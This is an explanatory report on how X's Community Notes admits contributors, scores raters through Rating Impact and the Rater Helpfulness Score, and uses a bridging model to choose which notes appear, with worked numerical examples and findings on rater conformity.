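# Who gets to write and rate: admission rules, rating records and volunteer bias in Community Notes, compared with random sampling for public consultations on AI behavior

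## How does Community Notes decide which notes the public sees?

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X, formerly Twitter, add short corrections or missing context to other people's posts. The volunteers, called contributors, write notes and rate one another's notes, and a public formula uses the ratings to determine each note's status. X says a note will appear under a post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

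The company built Community Notes as an alternative to having employees or professional fact-checkers judge posts. *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), an interview with the team behind the feature, lists three faults in the older methods: they often took days, a small staff could cover only a fraction of what circulates, and many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. The team therefore kept the company out of individual decisions. X has no button that promotes or demotes a particular note, and anyone can download the code and the ratings and recompute the results.

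Which notes the public sees therefore depends heavily on who the raters are. Raters apply, and X screens them by rules rather than drawing them at random from the public or even from its users. Organizations that consult the public on how AI systems should behave face a similar choice between screening volunteers and selecting people at random.

### From draft to status

A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a few lines of text and answers some multiple-choice questions about what is wrong with it. Most notes include a source. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found at least one link in 79.6% of the English-language notes from the program's first four years.

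At this stage only other contributors can see the note. They can rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and tick reasons for their choice. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter's own researchers, reports that contributors did a large majority of their note writing and rating on posts they came across while using Twitter normally, even though a separate page listed notes that needed more ratings. People who follow an author are therefore more likely than others to rate notes on that author's posts.

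A note can receive a status once it has five ratings. Helpful means that everyone on X sees the note beneath the post. Not Helpful means that contributors have rejected it. Notes that fall between the two are marked Needs More Ratings, and the public doesn't see them.

A note's status can change as ratings come in. The Columbia Journalism Review followed a note that refuted a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. A contributor proposed the note on the day of the post, and it became Helpful about three hours later. The person who posted the claim then asked the 160,000-plus subscribers of a Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note had returned to Needs More Ratings. This does not prove that the appeal caused the change. The journal's researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel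 and one other. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, reports that a note's status usually locks after two weeks.

Most notes don't get as far as the Kennedy note did. Mohammadi and colleagues found that by January 2025, 87.7% of all notes were rated Needs More Ratings and 8.3% Helpful. Of posts with a proposed note, 13.55% had ever carried a Helpful one. Notes that became Helpful took 26 hours on average to do so, by which time many posts have already had most of their readers. X partly compensates for this delay by notifying people who liked, reposted or replied to a post once its note has been on view for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

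### From counting votes to bridging

Under Twitter's original rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favorable, regardless of who had cast them. A political camp that supplied most of the ratings on a post could therefore push through any note it liked, and so could a group that coordinated its ratings.

On 28 February 2022 the company replaced this rule with one based on bridging, which means choosing notes rated well by people who usually disagree with each other, instead of the notes with the most votes. The software infers who disagrees with whom from contributors' past ratings, without asking about their politics.

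The engine is a model that predicts how each contributor will rate each note. Wojcik and colleagues adapted it from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products:

predicted rating = global intercept + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The model counts a Helpful rating as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The global intercept is raters' overall tendency to approve of notes. The rater intercept measures how lenient one contributor is, so that a Helpful rating from someone who rates every note Helpful counts for less. The model's main purpose is to estimate the note intercept, which is how helpful the note is after accounting for the raters' leniency and viewpoints.

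The last term handles viewpoint. Each rater has one number, the rater factor, which places them on the main line of disagreement, and each note has a number on the same line. The model adds the product of the two numbers to the predicted rating, which raises it when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. Nobody programs the line to run from left to right politically, but in practice it tends to. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, warn against reading the factor as a direct measure of ideology, since it reflects whatever divides raters in their behavior.

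The software estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. It minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as large, the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can and attributes only the rest to the quality of the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose the larger penalty because they were more worried about showing a bad note than about missing a good one.

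### Two notes with the same share of approval

Suppose twenty contributors rate each of two notes, and 90% of the ratings on each are Helpful. One note, on a post about a new tax law, argues that the law is fair. The other, on a post that claims to show today's bombing, links to a copy of the footage uploaded two years ago. The public would have seen both notes under the old 84% rule.

Suppose that the raters fall into two camps, with rater factors of +1 and −1 inferred from their earlier ratings. Suppose also, to simplify the arithmetic, that every rater is equally lenient (a rater intercept of 0) and that the global intercept is 0.3. These values are invented, but the penalties are the published ones, and each applies once per note.

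| | Camp +1: Helpful ratings | Camp −1: Helpful ratings | Share Helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax note | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Video note | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.60 |

For the tax note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1.0 for a rater in the +1 camp and 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for a rater in the −1 camp, which matches how the two camps voted. The note factor explains the split, so the intercept is only 0.20. The video note drew one dissenter from each camp, so viewpoint explains none of the variation in its ratings. Its approval is reflected in a higher intercept of 0.60, and the model predicts 0.3 + 0.60 = 0.9 for raters in both camps.

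In this simplified case, the note intercept is close to the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus the global intercept. For the tax note, that is the average of 100% and 0%, minus 0.3, or about 0.2. Sixteen extra supporters from the larger camp did not raise the intercept, because the two camps' approval rates in effect count equally, however many members of each camp rate the note.

The penalties matter most when no one from one camp has rated the note. If all twenty raters came from the +1 camp and all chose Helpful, the ratings would not show whether the note was good or merely partisan, because any intercept and factor that add up to 0.7 fit them equally well. Equal penalties would make each about 0.35. With the published penalties, the factor is 0.58 and the intercept is 0.12, so this unanimously rated note scores lower than the tax note, which at least two opponents had seen.

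### The threshold today

Under the 2022 rules, a note becomes Helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it is at most −0.08. Notes in between stay at Needs More Ratings. Of the video and tax notes, only the video note becomes Helpful.

Recent accounts still use the 0.40 threshold. Bertani and colleagues use both of the original cut-offs, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) also gives 0.4 as the point at which X shows a note. But X has since added to the rule. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists additional scoring models for particular topics and groups, minimum numbers of favorable ratings, and a requirement that the note factor lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which the tax note would also narrowly fail. The 0.40 threshold is therefore better understood as the main requirement than as the only one.

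Whether a note is published appears to depend mostly on its intercept. Andreou and Sirivianos re-estimated the model from X's public data and compared their intercepts with X's decisions. In a random pair of one published and one rejected note, the published note had the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. The note factor alone distinguished the two no better than chance. They ran this check on an earlier, smaller fit than their main one, but it still covered 1.57 million notes.

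In December 2021, Twitter tested whether bridging picks better notes than counting votes by surveying 7,387 users, some of whom saw misleading posts with a note and some without. Notes that passed the supermajority rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the post, and notes chosen by the new bridging model made them 41% less likely. Republicans found the model's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three. These figures come from Twitter's evaluation of its own product. An outside comparison is less decisive. Bertani and colleagues had evaluators judge 80 notes from before the change to the new model and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

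The program's selection method often leaves contested posts without a public note. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the most annotated post in their data, Donald Trump's mugshot post of August 2023, had 90 notes, none of which reached Helpful status. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, according to which 74% of accurate notes on the 2024 US election never reached the public. The program's designers accept some of this. Keith Coleman, who runs it at X, argues that a correct note that half the audience finds unfair will inform few of them and may reduce trust in the system. Informing people on both sides and keeping their trust is a reasonable goal for a labeling tool, but it means that a Needs More Ratings status is no evidence that a note is wrong.

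### A short history

Twitter opened the pilot, called Birdwatch, on 25 January 2021 with 500 people. For a long time it had between 1,000 and 10,000 contributors, and readers had to visit a separate site to see the notes. After 45 weeks, 2,558 people had written 15,368 notes. The bridging model went live in February 2022, and for some months about a fifth of US users could see Helpful notes under posts. In October 2022 Twitter extended this to everyone in the United States, reporting that people who saw a note were 15–35% less likely to like or retweet the post. It launched the notes worldwide that December.

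X claimed over 500,000 contributors in 70 countries in 2024 (Social Media Today, 2024) and one million in May 2025. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), addressed to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, put the figure at roughly 1.3 million by November 2025, but found that the number of active contributors and the volume of ratings had been roughly flat for two years. Indicator (2025), a publication that covers online deception, counted 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. It later reported that eight AI bots were writing half of all notes, so not all writers are still volunteers.

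Andreou and Sirivianos used Community Notes data running to June 2026. After they left out anyone with fewer than ten ratings, the data contained about 213 million ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes. Meta has also adopted the approach, and in 2025 it moved to replace its US fact-checking program with notes.

X limits whose input reaches the formula in three ways. First, it chooses whom to admit as contributors. Second, it decides which contributors may write notes using a running score, called Rating Impact, of how well their ratings matched the eventual outcome. Third, the software fits the model twice, and between rounds it drops raters whose Rater Helpfulness Score, which measures how often their early ratings matched the result, is too low.

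## Who may join, and how do they earn the right to write?

X screens applicants' accounts rather than their knowledge or opinions. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, X's 2025 documentation requires at least six months of activity on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record of following the rules. Successful applicants can rate notes immediately, but they must build up a score by rating other people's notes before they can write their own.

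### What X checks

The conditions have hardly changed since the pilot. In *Signing up*, a page of the early Birdwatch guide, Twitter also asked for a phone number that came from a trusted US carrier and wasn't used by any other Birdwatch account. It explained that the requirements made contributors more likely to be real people than bots or "adversary actors". The phone rule probably contributes most to this, because opening fifty accounts is easy but fifty working phone numbers cost money. Anyone planning to flood the ratings would also have to wait six months.

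X can't tell from these checks whether an applicant can judge evidence, or whether contributors as a group resemble its users. The checks also exclude some people who might add a missing viewpoint, such as newcomers to the platform and, during the pilot, anyone without a US phone number.

### A lottery among applicants

During the pilot, Twitter intended to admit everyone who met the conditions. If it had more applicants than places, it would choose among them in a random draw weighted toward recently active accounts, whose owners were more likely to take part. The draw would also favor accounts that followed and engaged with different tweets than existing contributors did, so that contributors would not come mostly from one ideology, background or field of interest.

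X now promises only to review applications "on a rolling, periodic basis". One of its executives, Wifredo Fernandez, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that X brings in new contributors every week through a "fair and randomized process", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The program had 800,000 contributors at the time, more than 30,000 of them in Canada. Fernandez's description leaves open whether X still favors active accounts and those with unusual interests.

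Choosing at random among applicants overrepresents groups that are more likely to apply. Suppose a platform has one million users, of whom 100,000 follow politics closely. If 5% of this group and 0.1% of the other 900,000 users apply, the program has 5,000 applicants who follow politics closely and 900 who don't. If it picks 1,000 at random, about 850 of them will follow politics closely, compared with a tenth of all users. Every applicant has the same 17% chance of being picked, but the 994,100 users who didn't apply have none. Admitting more applicants would not fix this, because the share would still be about 85% even if the program took all 5,900.

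Twitter's preference for accounts with different interests could have reduced an imbalance like this one. In the example, the program could admit all 900 less political applicants and only 100 of the others, which would match the users on that one trait. But those 900 are still the one in a thousand who wanted to spend time checking strangers' posts, and they may differ from everyone else in ways the program doesn't measure. Favoring active accounts probably makes the mismatch worse, since people who rarely use the platform have a smaller chance of admission even when they do apply.

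### Rating Impact

In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would have to earn the right to write notes. They start with a Rating Impact of zero and can write once it reaches five. Mohammadi and colleagues give the same threshold from X's 2025 documentation, so it appears to have stayed the same after the platform changed its owner and name.

According to the company's explanation, quoted in Social Media Today, a contributor's Rating Impact rises when they rate a note before it has a status and their rating matches the status it eventually receives. It falls when their rating is the opposite of that status. A note that stays at Needs More Ratings does not affect the score.

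The exact formula is in X's scoring code, which still uses the old name, Birdwatch, internally. In a copy from August 2025, it is:

Rating Impact = matching ratings − conflicting ratings − Helpful ratings on notes that became Not Helpful

The last term subtracts some of the conflicting ratings a second time, so a contributor loses one point for rating a note Not Helpful if it later becomes Helpful, but two points for rating a note Helpful if it later becomes Not Helpful. The larger penalty fits the program's general preference for missing a good note over publishing a bad one.

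Only early ratings count, because otherwise people could collect points by copying the status of notes that already had one. X calls these early ratings "valid" and defines them in the 2024 copy of its guide page *Contributor helpfulness scores*. Contributors must rate a note within 48 hours of its creation, because X releases all the ratings to the public after that. They must also rate it before it first becomes Helpful or Not Helpful. If a note later switches between those two labels, ratings made before the latest switch count as well. The code applies the same filter to Rating Impact.

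The score rewards contributors for matching a note's status, not the majority's view. Social Media Today missed this role of bridging when it described the score as a way to make sure that contributors aren't outliers and that most Twitter users find their input useful. In the earlier example, the tax note stays at Needs More Ratings, so the 18 people who rated it Helpful would gain nothing and its two opponents would lose nothing. The 18 who rated the video note Helpful before it received its status would each gain a point, and the two dissenters would each lose one. Contributors who mostly rate notes on bitterly contested posts can therefore be slow to earn the right to write, however careful they are.

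Twitter at first applied the rule only to new contributors, but extended it to everyone in December 2022, the technology site BGR reported in *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. Contributors who had joined before September could keep writing if they had a Rating Impact of at least five or a Writing Impact, the equivalent score for notes, of at least one. Twitter said it made the change because the September rule had raised average note quality "so much".

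That claim is plausible, but the effect is hard to attribute to the rule alone. In the announcement that introduced the rule, Twitter also promised to admit larger groups of applicants and show notes to more people in the US. Comparing notes from before and after September would therefore pick up the effects of all three changes.

### A newcomer's ledger

The table follows an invented newcomer through twelve ratings, using the formula in X's code.

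| Note | Newcomer's rating | Note's later status | Change | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful | Helpful | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | Helpful | Needs More Ratings | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Not Helpful | Not Helpful | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | Helpful | Needs More Ratings | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Helpful, but after the note had its status | Helpful | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Helpful | Not Helpful | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | Helpful | Helpful | +1 | 1 |
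| 8 | Not Helpful | Needs More Ratings | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Not Helpful | Helpful | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | Helpful | Helpful | +1 | 1 |
| 11 | Not Helpful | Not Helpful | +1 | 2 |
| 12 | Helpful | Helpful | +1 | 3 |

Six ratings matched and two conflicted, one of them on Note 6, which became Not Helpful, so the score is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The newcomer can't write yet. They would have reached the required five points by skipping Note 6, or six by rating it Not Helpful.

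Real newcomers usually wait longer for their points, because nine of these twelve notes reached a status and most real notes never do. The cross-language study *Community Notes* found that an average of 13.72% of notes became Helpful or Not Helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes. At that rate, one or two of the twelve would have counted, and a contributor who picked notes at random and never misjudged one would need about 36 ratings to earn five points. In languages with 100 to 999 notes, where the average was 9.95%, the same contributor would need about 50.

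People who rate only in the smallest languages may have no way to earn the right to write. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no Helpful notes and only 17 had any Not Helpful ones. So in at least 25 of them no note had reached either status, and the score of someone who rated only in one of those languages would have stayed at zero.

Contributors can do better than picking notes to rate at random. X lists notes that lack ratings in a "Needs Your Help" tab and sends alerts about them, and a note that gets many ratings probably has a better chance of reaching a status.

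The double penalty also prevents contributors from quickly earning the right to write by rating every note Helpful without reading it. At the program's overall rates (8.3% of notes Helpful, about 4% Not Helpful), a contributor who rated 100 random notes Helpful in time for the ratings to count would gain 8.3 points and lose 8.0, a net gain of 0.3. With a single penalty, they would gain 4.3 points per 100 ratings and could start writing after about 116.

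### How writers lose the right

X can withdraw the right to write, but only because of the notes a contributor has written. In the code, contributors who have unlocked writing do not lose it if their Rating Impact later falls below five. *Auditing the Auditors* raises the concern that contributors may match their ratings to the expected majority to gain or retain writing privileges. The code somewhat narrows this concern, because only contributors trying to earn the right, or to win it back, have this reason to conform.

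According to *Auditing the Auditors*, the main restriction stops contributors from submitting new notes if at least three of their five most recent ones received Not Helpful status. X's code warns them at two. When selecting the five, it takes notes with a status before undecided ones, so writers can't push out a rejected note by publishing a batch that nobody rates.

The code contains a second, stricter rule for writers with a negative Writing Impact, which is the number of their notes that became Helpful minus the number that became Not Helpful. A single Not Helpful note is enough to lock them out. If a newcomer's first note to reach a status becomes Not Helpful, their Writing Impact falls to −1 and they immediately lose the right to write. About a third of all notes that reach a status end up as Not Helpful, so this would happen to many beginners even if they wrote as well as everyone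 else. The three-in-five rule therefore matters mainly for writers who already have some successful notes.

Locked writers can still rate notes, and they return to writing by raising their Rating Impact. They must reach five points above the score they had at a first lock, ten above it at a second and fifteen above it at a third. A contributor who unlocked writing at five points and was locked straight away would have to reach 10, and then 20 and 35 if each later lock came as soon as they had recovered. A score below zero counts as zero in this calculation. Birdwatch Archive's *Enrollment Status Change* shows a locked writer in May 2024 who needed a score of 19. Under this formula, that would fit someone with 14 points at a first lock, 9 at a second or 4 at a third.

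### Top writers

In X's code, contributors become top writers when their Writing Impact is at least 10 and equals at least 4% of the total number of notes they have written. Someone with 14 Helpful notes and 4 Not Helpful ones has a Writing Impact of 10. They qualify if they have written 200 notes in total (5%), but not if they have written 300 (3.3%).

A writer with average results would just meet the 4% requirement, because Helpful notes exceeded Not Helpful ones by about 4.3% of all notes across the whole program. But that writer would need more than 230 notes to reach a Writing Impact of 10. For most people, the impact requirement is therefore harder to meet, and it favors those with time to write many notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2023 report suggesting that most contributors had not yet written a Helpful note.

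Top writers, unlike other contributors, can see which posts users want notes on. X has let ordinary users request notes since mid-2024. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 1.69 million people who had made requests by May 2025, more than the number of contributors. Anyone with a verified phone number could ask, but top writers saw the requests only if a post had at least five, and just 6.3% of requested posts did.

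Requests for notes give people outside the program some influence over which posts contributors look at, but none over what they write. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, found that posts users wanted checked averaged 4.8 million views, compared with 2.2 million for posts on which contributors wrote notes. Chuai and colleagues found that top writers wrote notes sooner when they were shown the requests. The resulting notes also scored as more helpful and less polarized than others, which the researchers attribute partly to top writers picking more misleading posts.

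The safeguard of one phone number per person does little to restrict the AI systems that now write notes. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a single AI writer may operate several accounts. Most of the AI-written notes that became Helpful were on posts where no person had proposed a note. Only people can rate notes, however, so the rules for admitting raters still determine whose approval an AI-written note needs.

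### Other platforms

YouTube, Meta and TikTok have borrowed the idea, according to Chuai and colleagues. TikTok's version, Footnotes, is also meant to add context to misleading posts and correct them.

Meta's entry conditions are close to X's. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), which seeks a policy advisory opinion from the company's Oversight Board, contributors must be over 18 and have an account that is in good standing and at least six months old. They must also have a verified phone number or use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The second option helps people who don't want to give Meta their number, but it may also help someone with several accounts, since many services let people generate login codes with a free app.

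Meta defines a clean record more specifically than X does. According to its help page on *Community Notes*, Meta excludes accounts that have broken its rules against the most severe harms, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and accounts that have repeatedly broken its other rules. A single minor violation therefore does not necessarily disqualify an account.

Meta also admits people by lottery, taking those who meet the conditions "gradually and randomly" from a waitlist. When it announced that testing would begin in March 2025, about 200,000 people in the United States had signed up, according to PhoneArena, and the list was still open. As on X, the lottery could select only people who had volunteered.

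## How does a contributor's record change the weight of their ratings?

X uses a record called the Rater Helpfulness Score to decide how much a contributor's ratings count. The score is the share of a contributor's early ratings that matched the outcome, minus penalties. If it is below 0.66, X leaves that person's ratings out when it settles a note's status. Rating Impact, the running total that unlocks writing, is separate and doesn't affect how much ratings count.

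People often misdescribe the filter on ratings. *Community Notes by X* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, wrongly ties it to Rating Impact. Some academic papers also state that contributors with low scores lose the right to rate, but X's published rules do not support this. The Community Notes guide, in a copy from about September 2024, describes how X filters out low scorers' ratings but does not mention them losing the right to rate. The filter in the Community Notes scoring code only removes ratings from the data before the model runs again. The lock that Twitter announced in 2022 for people who repeatedly write bad notes applied only to writing.

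A contributor may be able to write notes even though their ratings don't count, or the reverse. The newcomer in the earlier example had six matching ratings and two conflicting ones. Their Rating Impact of 3 was too low to write, but their Rater Helpfulness Score is 6/8, or 0.75, so their ratings count. A veteran with 60 matching and 40 conflicting ratings, ten of which were Helpful ratings on notes that became Not Helpful, has a Rating Impact of 60 − 40 − 10 = 10 and can write, but their score is 0.60, so their ratings don't count. Rating Impact is a running total and the Rater Helpfulness Score is a share, so rating more notes with the same accuracy can raise the first but not the second.

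### What goes into the score

The guide gives the formula as:

Rater Helpfulness Score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a contributor has made, s is how many of those matched the note's status, and h is the number of Helpful ratings they gave to notes that other raters judged abusive.

Valid ratings are the early ratings that also count toward Rating Impact, made within 48 hours and before the note has a status. Suppose a contributor has matched 10 of 20 notes, for a score of 0.50. If late ratings counted, they could look up 20 notes that already had a status, rate each one to match and raise their score to 30/40, or 0.75, in a few minutes. According to the guide, the rule also rewards people for rating quickly. A late rating still affects the note as much as an early one, but it doesn't change the rater's own score.

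X penalizes contributors who rate an abusive note Helpful, but not those who rate it Somewhat Helpful. Raters can tick spam, harassment or abuse as a reason for a Not Helpful rating, and X uses these ticks to fit a model similar to its main one. A note must score at least 2 in this model to trigger the penalty. The guide describes a flat deduction of 10 per note, but in the code the deduction rises with the abuse score, from 10 at a score of 2 to 15 at a score of 3. Late ratings can also be penalized, although they never earn credit.

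The table shows how much one such rating costs, using the flat deduction.

| Matching ratings (s) | Helpful ratings on abusive notes (h) | Valid ratings (t) | Score | Do the ratings count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 20 | 14/20 = 0.70 | Yes |
| 14 | 1 | 20 | 4/20 = 0.20 | No |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 10/20 = 0.50 | No |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 20/30 = 0.67 | Yes |

Even a contributor who has otherwise matched every status needs 30 valid ratings to stay above 0.66 after one mistake of this kind. The contributor in the second row would need another 28 consecutive matching ratings to get back above 0.66. Only about one note in eight ever reaches a status, so this would take well over 200 ratings on randomly chosen notes.

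The abuse penalty is harsh, but without it people could easily pass the 0.66 test without reading the notes. About two thirds of the notes that reach a status become Helpful, so someone who rated every note Helpful would score about 0.67 and just pass. Someone who rated every note Not Helpful would score about 0.33. The penalty probably catches many of the people who approve everything, since they will eventually approve an abusive note.

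### Four tests

X includes a contributor's ratings in the second scoring round only if the contributor passes these tests:

- They have made at least 10 ratings on notes that have five or more ratings, and at least one of their ratings is valid.
- Their Rater Helpfulness Score is at least 0.66.
- If they have written notes that received five or more ratings, the share of those notes that became Helpful is at least five times the share that became Not Helpful.
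- The average intercept of those same notes is at least 0.05.

The minimum of 10 ratings gives the model enough data to compare a new rater with others. The last two tests apply only to writers, who can lose their influence as raters because of a badly received note. A writer with three Helpful notes and one Not Helpful note can keep writing, but their ratings stop counting until they have five Helpful notes to offset the bad one. Rating well does not restore their influence, and deleting the note doesn't either, because X still counts the labels of notes deleted after 19 May 2022.

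According to the guide, the five-to-one rule removes only a small percentage of raters, even though Helpful notes outnumber Not Helpful ones by only about two to one across the program. This is probably because most notes never get a status, and a writer with no Helpful or Not Helpful notes scores exactly zero, which is enough to pass.

The latest copy of the Community Notes scoring code, from August 2025, still applies these tests, with the same four values as defaults. According to the Community Notes repository's README, X exports the code whenever it updates the live scorer. X turns the filter off in its topic models, which have fewer ratings to work with, so a contributor excluded from the main model can still have some influence there. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, reported in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* that X had announced a pilot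 of a new scoring method in November 2025. The tests may not apply to notes in that pilot.

### The two rounds, step by step

The guide describes two rounds of scoring. In the code, they consist of six steps:

1. X drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, then fits the model to what remains.
2. It uses the resulting intercepts to give each note a provisional status.
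3. It compares every contributor's valid ratings with these provisional statuses and sets aside the raters who fail the tests.
4. It uses the remaining raters' ticks to identify abusive notes, recalculates all the scores with the penalty included, and applies the tests again.
5. It fits the model a second time, using only the ratings of people who passed.
6. A separate program takes in the newest ratings, removes those from people who failed, and calculates the final intercept and status of each note.

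In the last step, X keeps each rater's factor and leniency fixed at the values from step 5 and estimates only the notes' numbers. According to Community Notes' *Open-source code* page, X runs the two programs separately, each as often as possible on the latest data. If a contributor's record improves today, their ratings therefore don't count until the earlier steps run again.

In step 1, X first fits the model to one fixed group of contributors and uses the result as a starting point for everyone else. Otherwise, groups that rarely rate the same notes could swap ends on the line of disagreement between runs.

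Wojcik and colleagues introduced the filter to "prevent very low-quality users from influencing note scoring". According to the guide, it also makes manipulation harder. If someone opens twenty accounts to push misleading notes, their ratings will often conflict with the provisional statuses, and the accounts will lose their influence unless they match other raters about two thirds of the time. But the score ignores notes that stay at Needs More Ratings, so accounts that build up a good record on uncontroversial notes can rate contested ones however they like, as long as those notes stay at that status.

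In 2022 the filter removed a large part of the pool. After 45 weeks, 7,544 people had rated at least one note, and 3,261 of them had made the required ten ratings. The helpfulness tests then removed roughly half of those raters and half of their ratings, leaving about 1,600 people, a little over a fifth of all raters. The number of notes with a score fell from 7,088 to 5,787. It is unclear whether the filter still removes as large a share, since the pool is now much larger and the rules have changed somewhat.

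It is also hard to tell how much filtering out raters improves the notes, because Twitter's survey compared the entire procedure, including bridging, with simple vote counting.

### What has changed since 2022

The thresholds are the same as in the 2022 paper. The main change is which ratings are valid. Originally, only a note's first five ratings could be valid, which guaranteed that they came before the note got a status, since that takes five ratings. For notes written from 18 May 2022 onward, X accepts any rating made before the first status, within the 48-hour limit. If a note collects 40 ratings before it becomes Helpful, all 40 raters now get a result on their record, instead of five. This gives more contributors the single valid rating they need to take part in the second round, and regular contributors' scores depend less on luck.

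The abuse penalty was also added after the paper. In the 2022 version, the score was just the share of valid ratings that matched, so a contributor with 14 matches out of 20 kept their influence no matter how many abusive notes they had approved.

### Graded weights in the diligence scorer

In the main model, a contributor's weight is either zero or one. A contributor with a score of 0.66 has as much influence as one with a perfect record, while a contributor with 0.65 has none. X uses finer weights in the note-diligence scorer, another part of the system, which estimates whether a note's writer was careless with facts and sources.

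The diligence scorer uses three of the reasons raters can tick for a Not Helpful rating: the note is incorrect, its sources are missing or unreliable, or its sources are irrelevant. Like the main model, it gives each note an intercept and a factor, and it starts with the raters' viewpoints from the main model. A high intercept here is bad because it means people who usually disagree found the same kind of fault with the note. X applies a cut-off of 0.263 to this score when it assigns final statuses, apparently to stop popular but poorly sourced notes from becoming Helpful.

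The scorer also estimates a number for each rater, called reputation in the code, that sets how strongly their ticks affect a note's score. If one rater had a reputation of 1.5 and another 0.5, the first rater's tick would move the score about three times as far as the same tick from the second. The software estimates reputations from the pattern of ticks, not from the Rater Helpfulness Score, so two contributors with the same Rater Helpfulness Score can have different reputations. The approach resembles inverse-variance weighting, which gives less noisy raters more weight.

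The graded weights are used in addition to the filter. The diligence scorer receives only the ratings that passed the four tests, so ratings from someone with a score of 0.65 have no effect here either.

### The circularity

The guide says that a valid rating earns credit if it matches the note's "final" status. In the code, X compares ratings with the provisional statuses from the first round, because the final ones don't exist yet. Contributors who disagreed with those statuses often enough don't take part in the second round, so the people who remain are more likely to confirm them.

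Suppose 100 contributors rate a set of notes, and 20 of them reject any note without a link. These strict raters come equally from both political camps, so viewpoint doesn't explain their votes. As in the earlier example, every rater is equally lenient and the global intercept is 0.3. On a typical note without a link, 72 of the other 80 raters choose Helpful, for 72% approval and an intercept of about 0.42. The note provisionally becomes Helpful, which conflicts with the strict raters' votes. If notes like this make up 40% of those that reach a status, the strict raters match the status only 60% of the time, and X drops their ratings.

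Removing the strict raters also affects other notes. Suppose 68 of the 80 approve of a different note without a link. In the first round its intercept is about 0.38, just short of the 0.40 it needs. Without the strict raters, its approval rate rises from 68% to 85% and its intercept to about 0.55, so X shows it to the public. The filter is meant to remove careless or contrary raters, but if the strict raters were right to insist on sources, X has removed the people who were holding back a poor note. The score can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures agreement with other raters and includes no outside check on accuracy.

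X identifies abuse through a similar loop. It uses the ticks of raters who have already passed the tests once to decide which notes are abusive, then excludes other raters who approved of those notes. A contributor's own rating also helps to determine the provisional status that X compares it with. This matters little on a note with 200 ratings, but on a note with five, each rating is a fifth of the evidence used to judge it.

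Bridging limits the harm from this circularity. As with Rating Impact, neither camp loses points over a note that splits them and stays at Needs More Ratings, so a political minority does not drop out merely for being outnumbered. The circularity is more of a problem for people whose disagreement doesn't follow the main dividing line, such as the strict raters in the example. They get another chance in each run, because X starts again from the full set of ratings and includes everyone with at least ten ratings in the first round, even those it excluded from the second round of the previous run.

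## Does rewarding agreement with the outcome change how people rate?

The strict raters in the last example could keep their influence by approving notes without links, even when they think the notes are poor. This would also raise their Rating Impact. If many contributors rated this way, their ratings would no longer record what they think, and X would lose information about where people disagree.

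The main evidence that rewarding agreement with the outcome changes how people rate comes from *Auditing the Auditors*, in which Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues compare ratings from before and after Twitter introduced Rating Impact in September 2022. They found that contributors on the smaller side of the main divide moved toward the larger side, which they interpret as strategic conformity. The movement is clear in their data, but it is much less clear that Rating Impact caused it, because the program changed in several other ways that autumn and the new rule did not yet constrain most of the people who moved.

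### Before and after 1 October 2022

X publishes the ratings but not the rater factors, note factors or intercepts, so the researchers re-estimated them. For each week from June 2022 to May 2023, they ran X's published code on all the ratings up to that week. They used 1 October 2022 as the dividing date. They called the larger of the two sides of raters the majority.

| Measure | Before | After |
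|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between viewpoint and rating (1,202 contributors) | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, uncontroversial topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Error when predicting the next week's ratings (mean squared) | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The raters who stayed on the minority side also moved closer to the center. Their average distance from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41.

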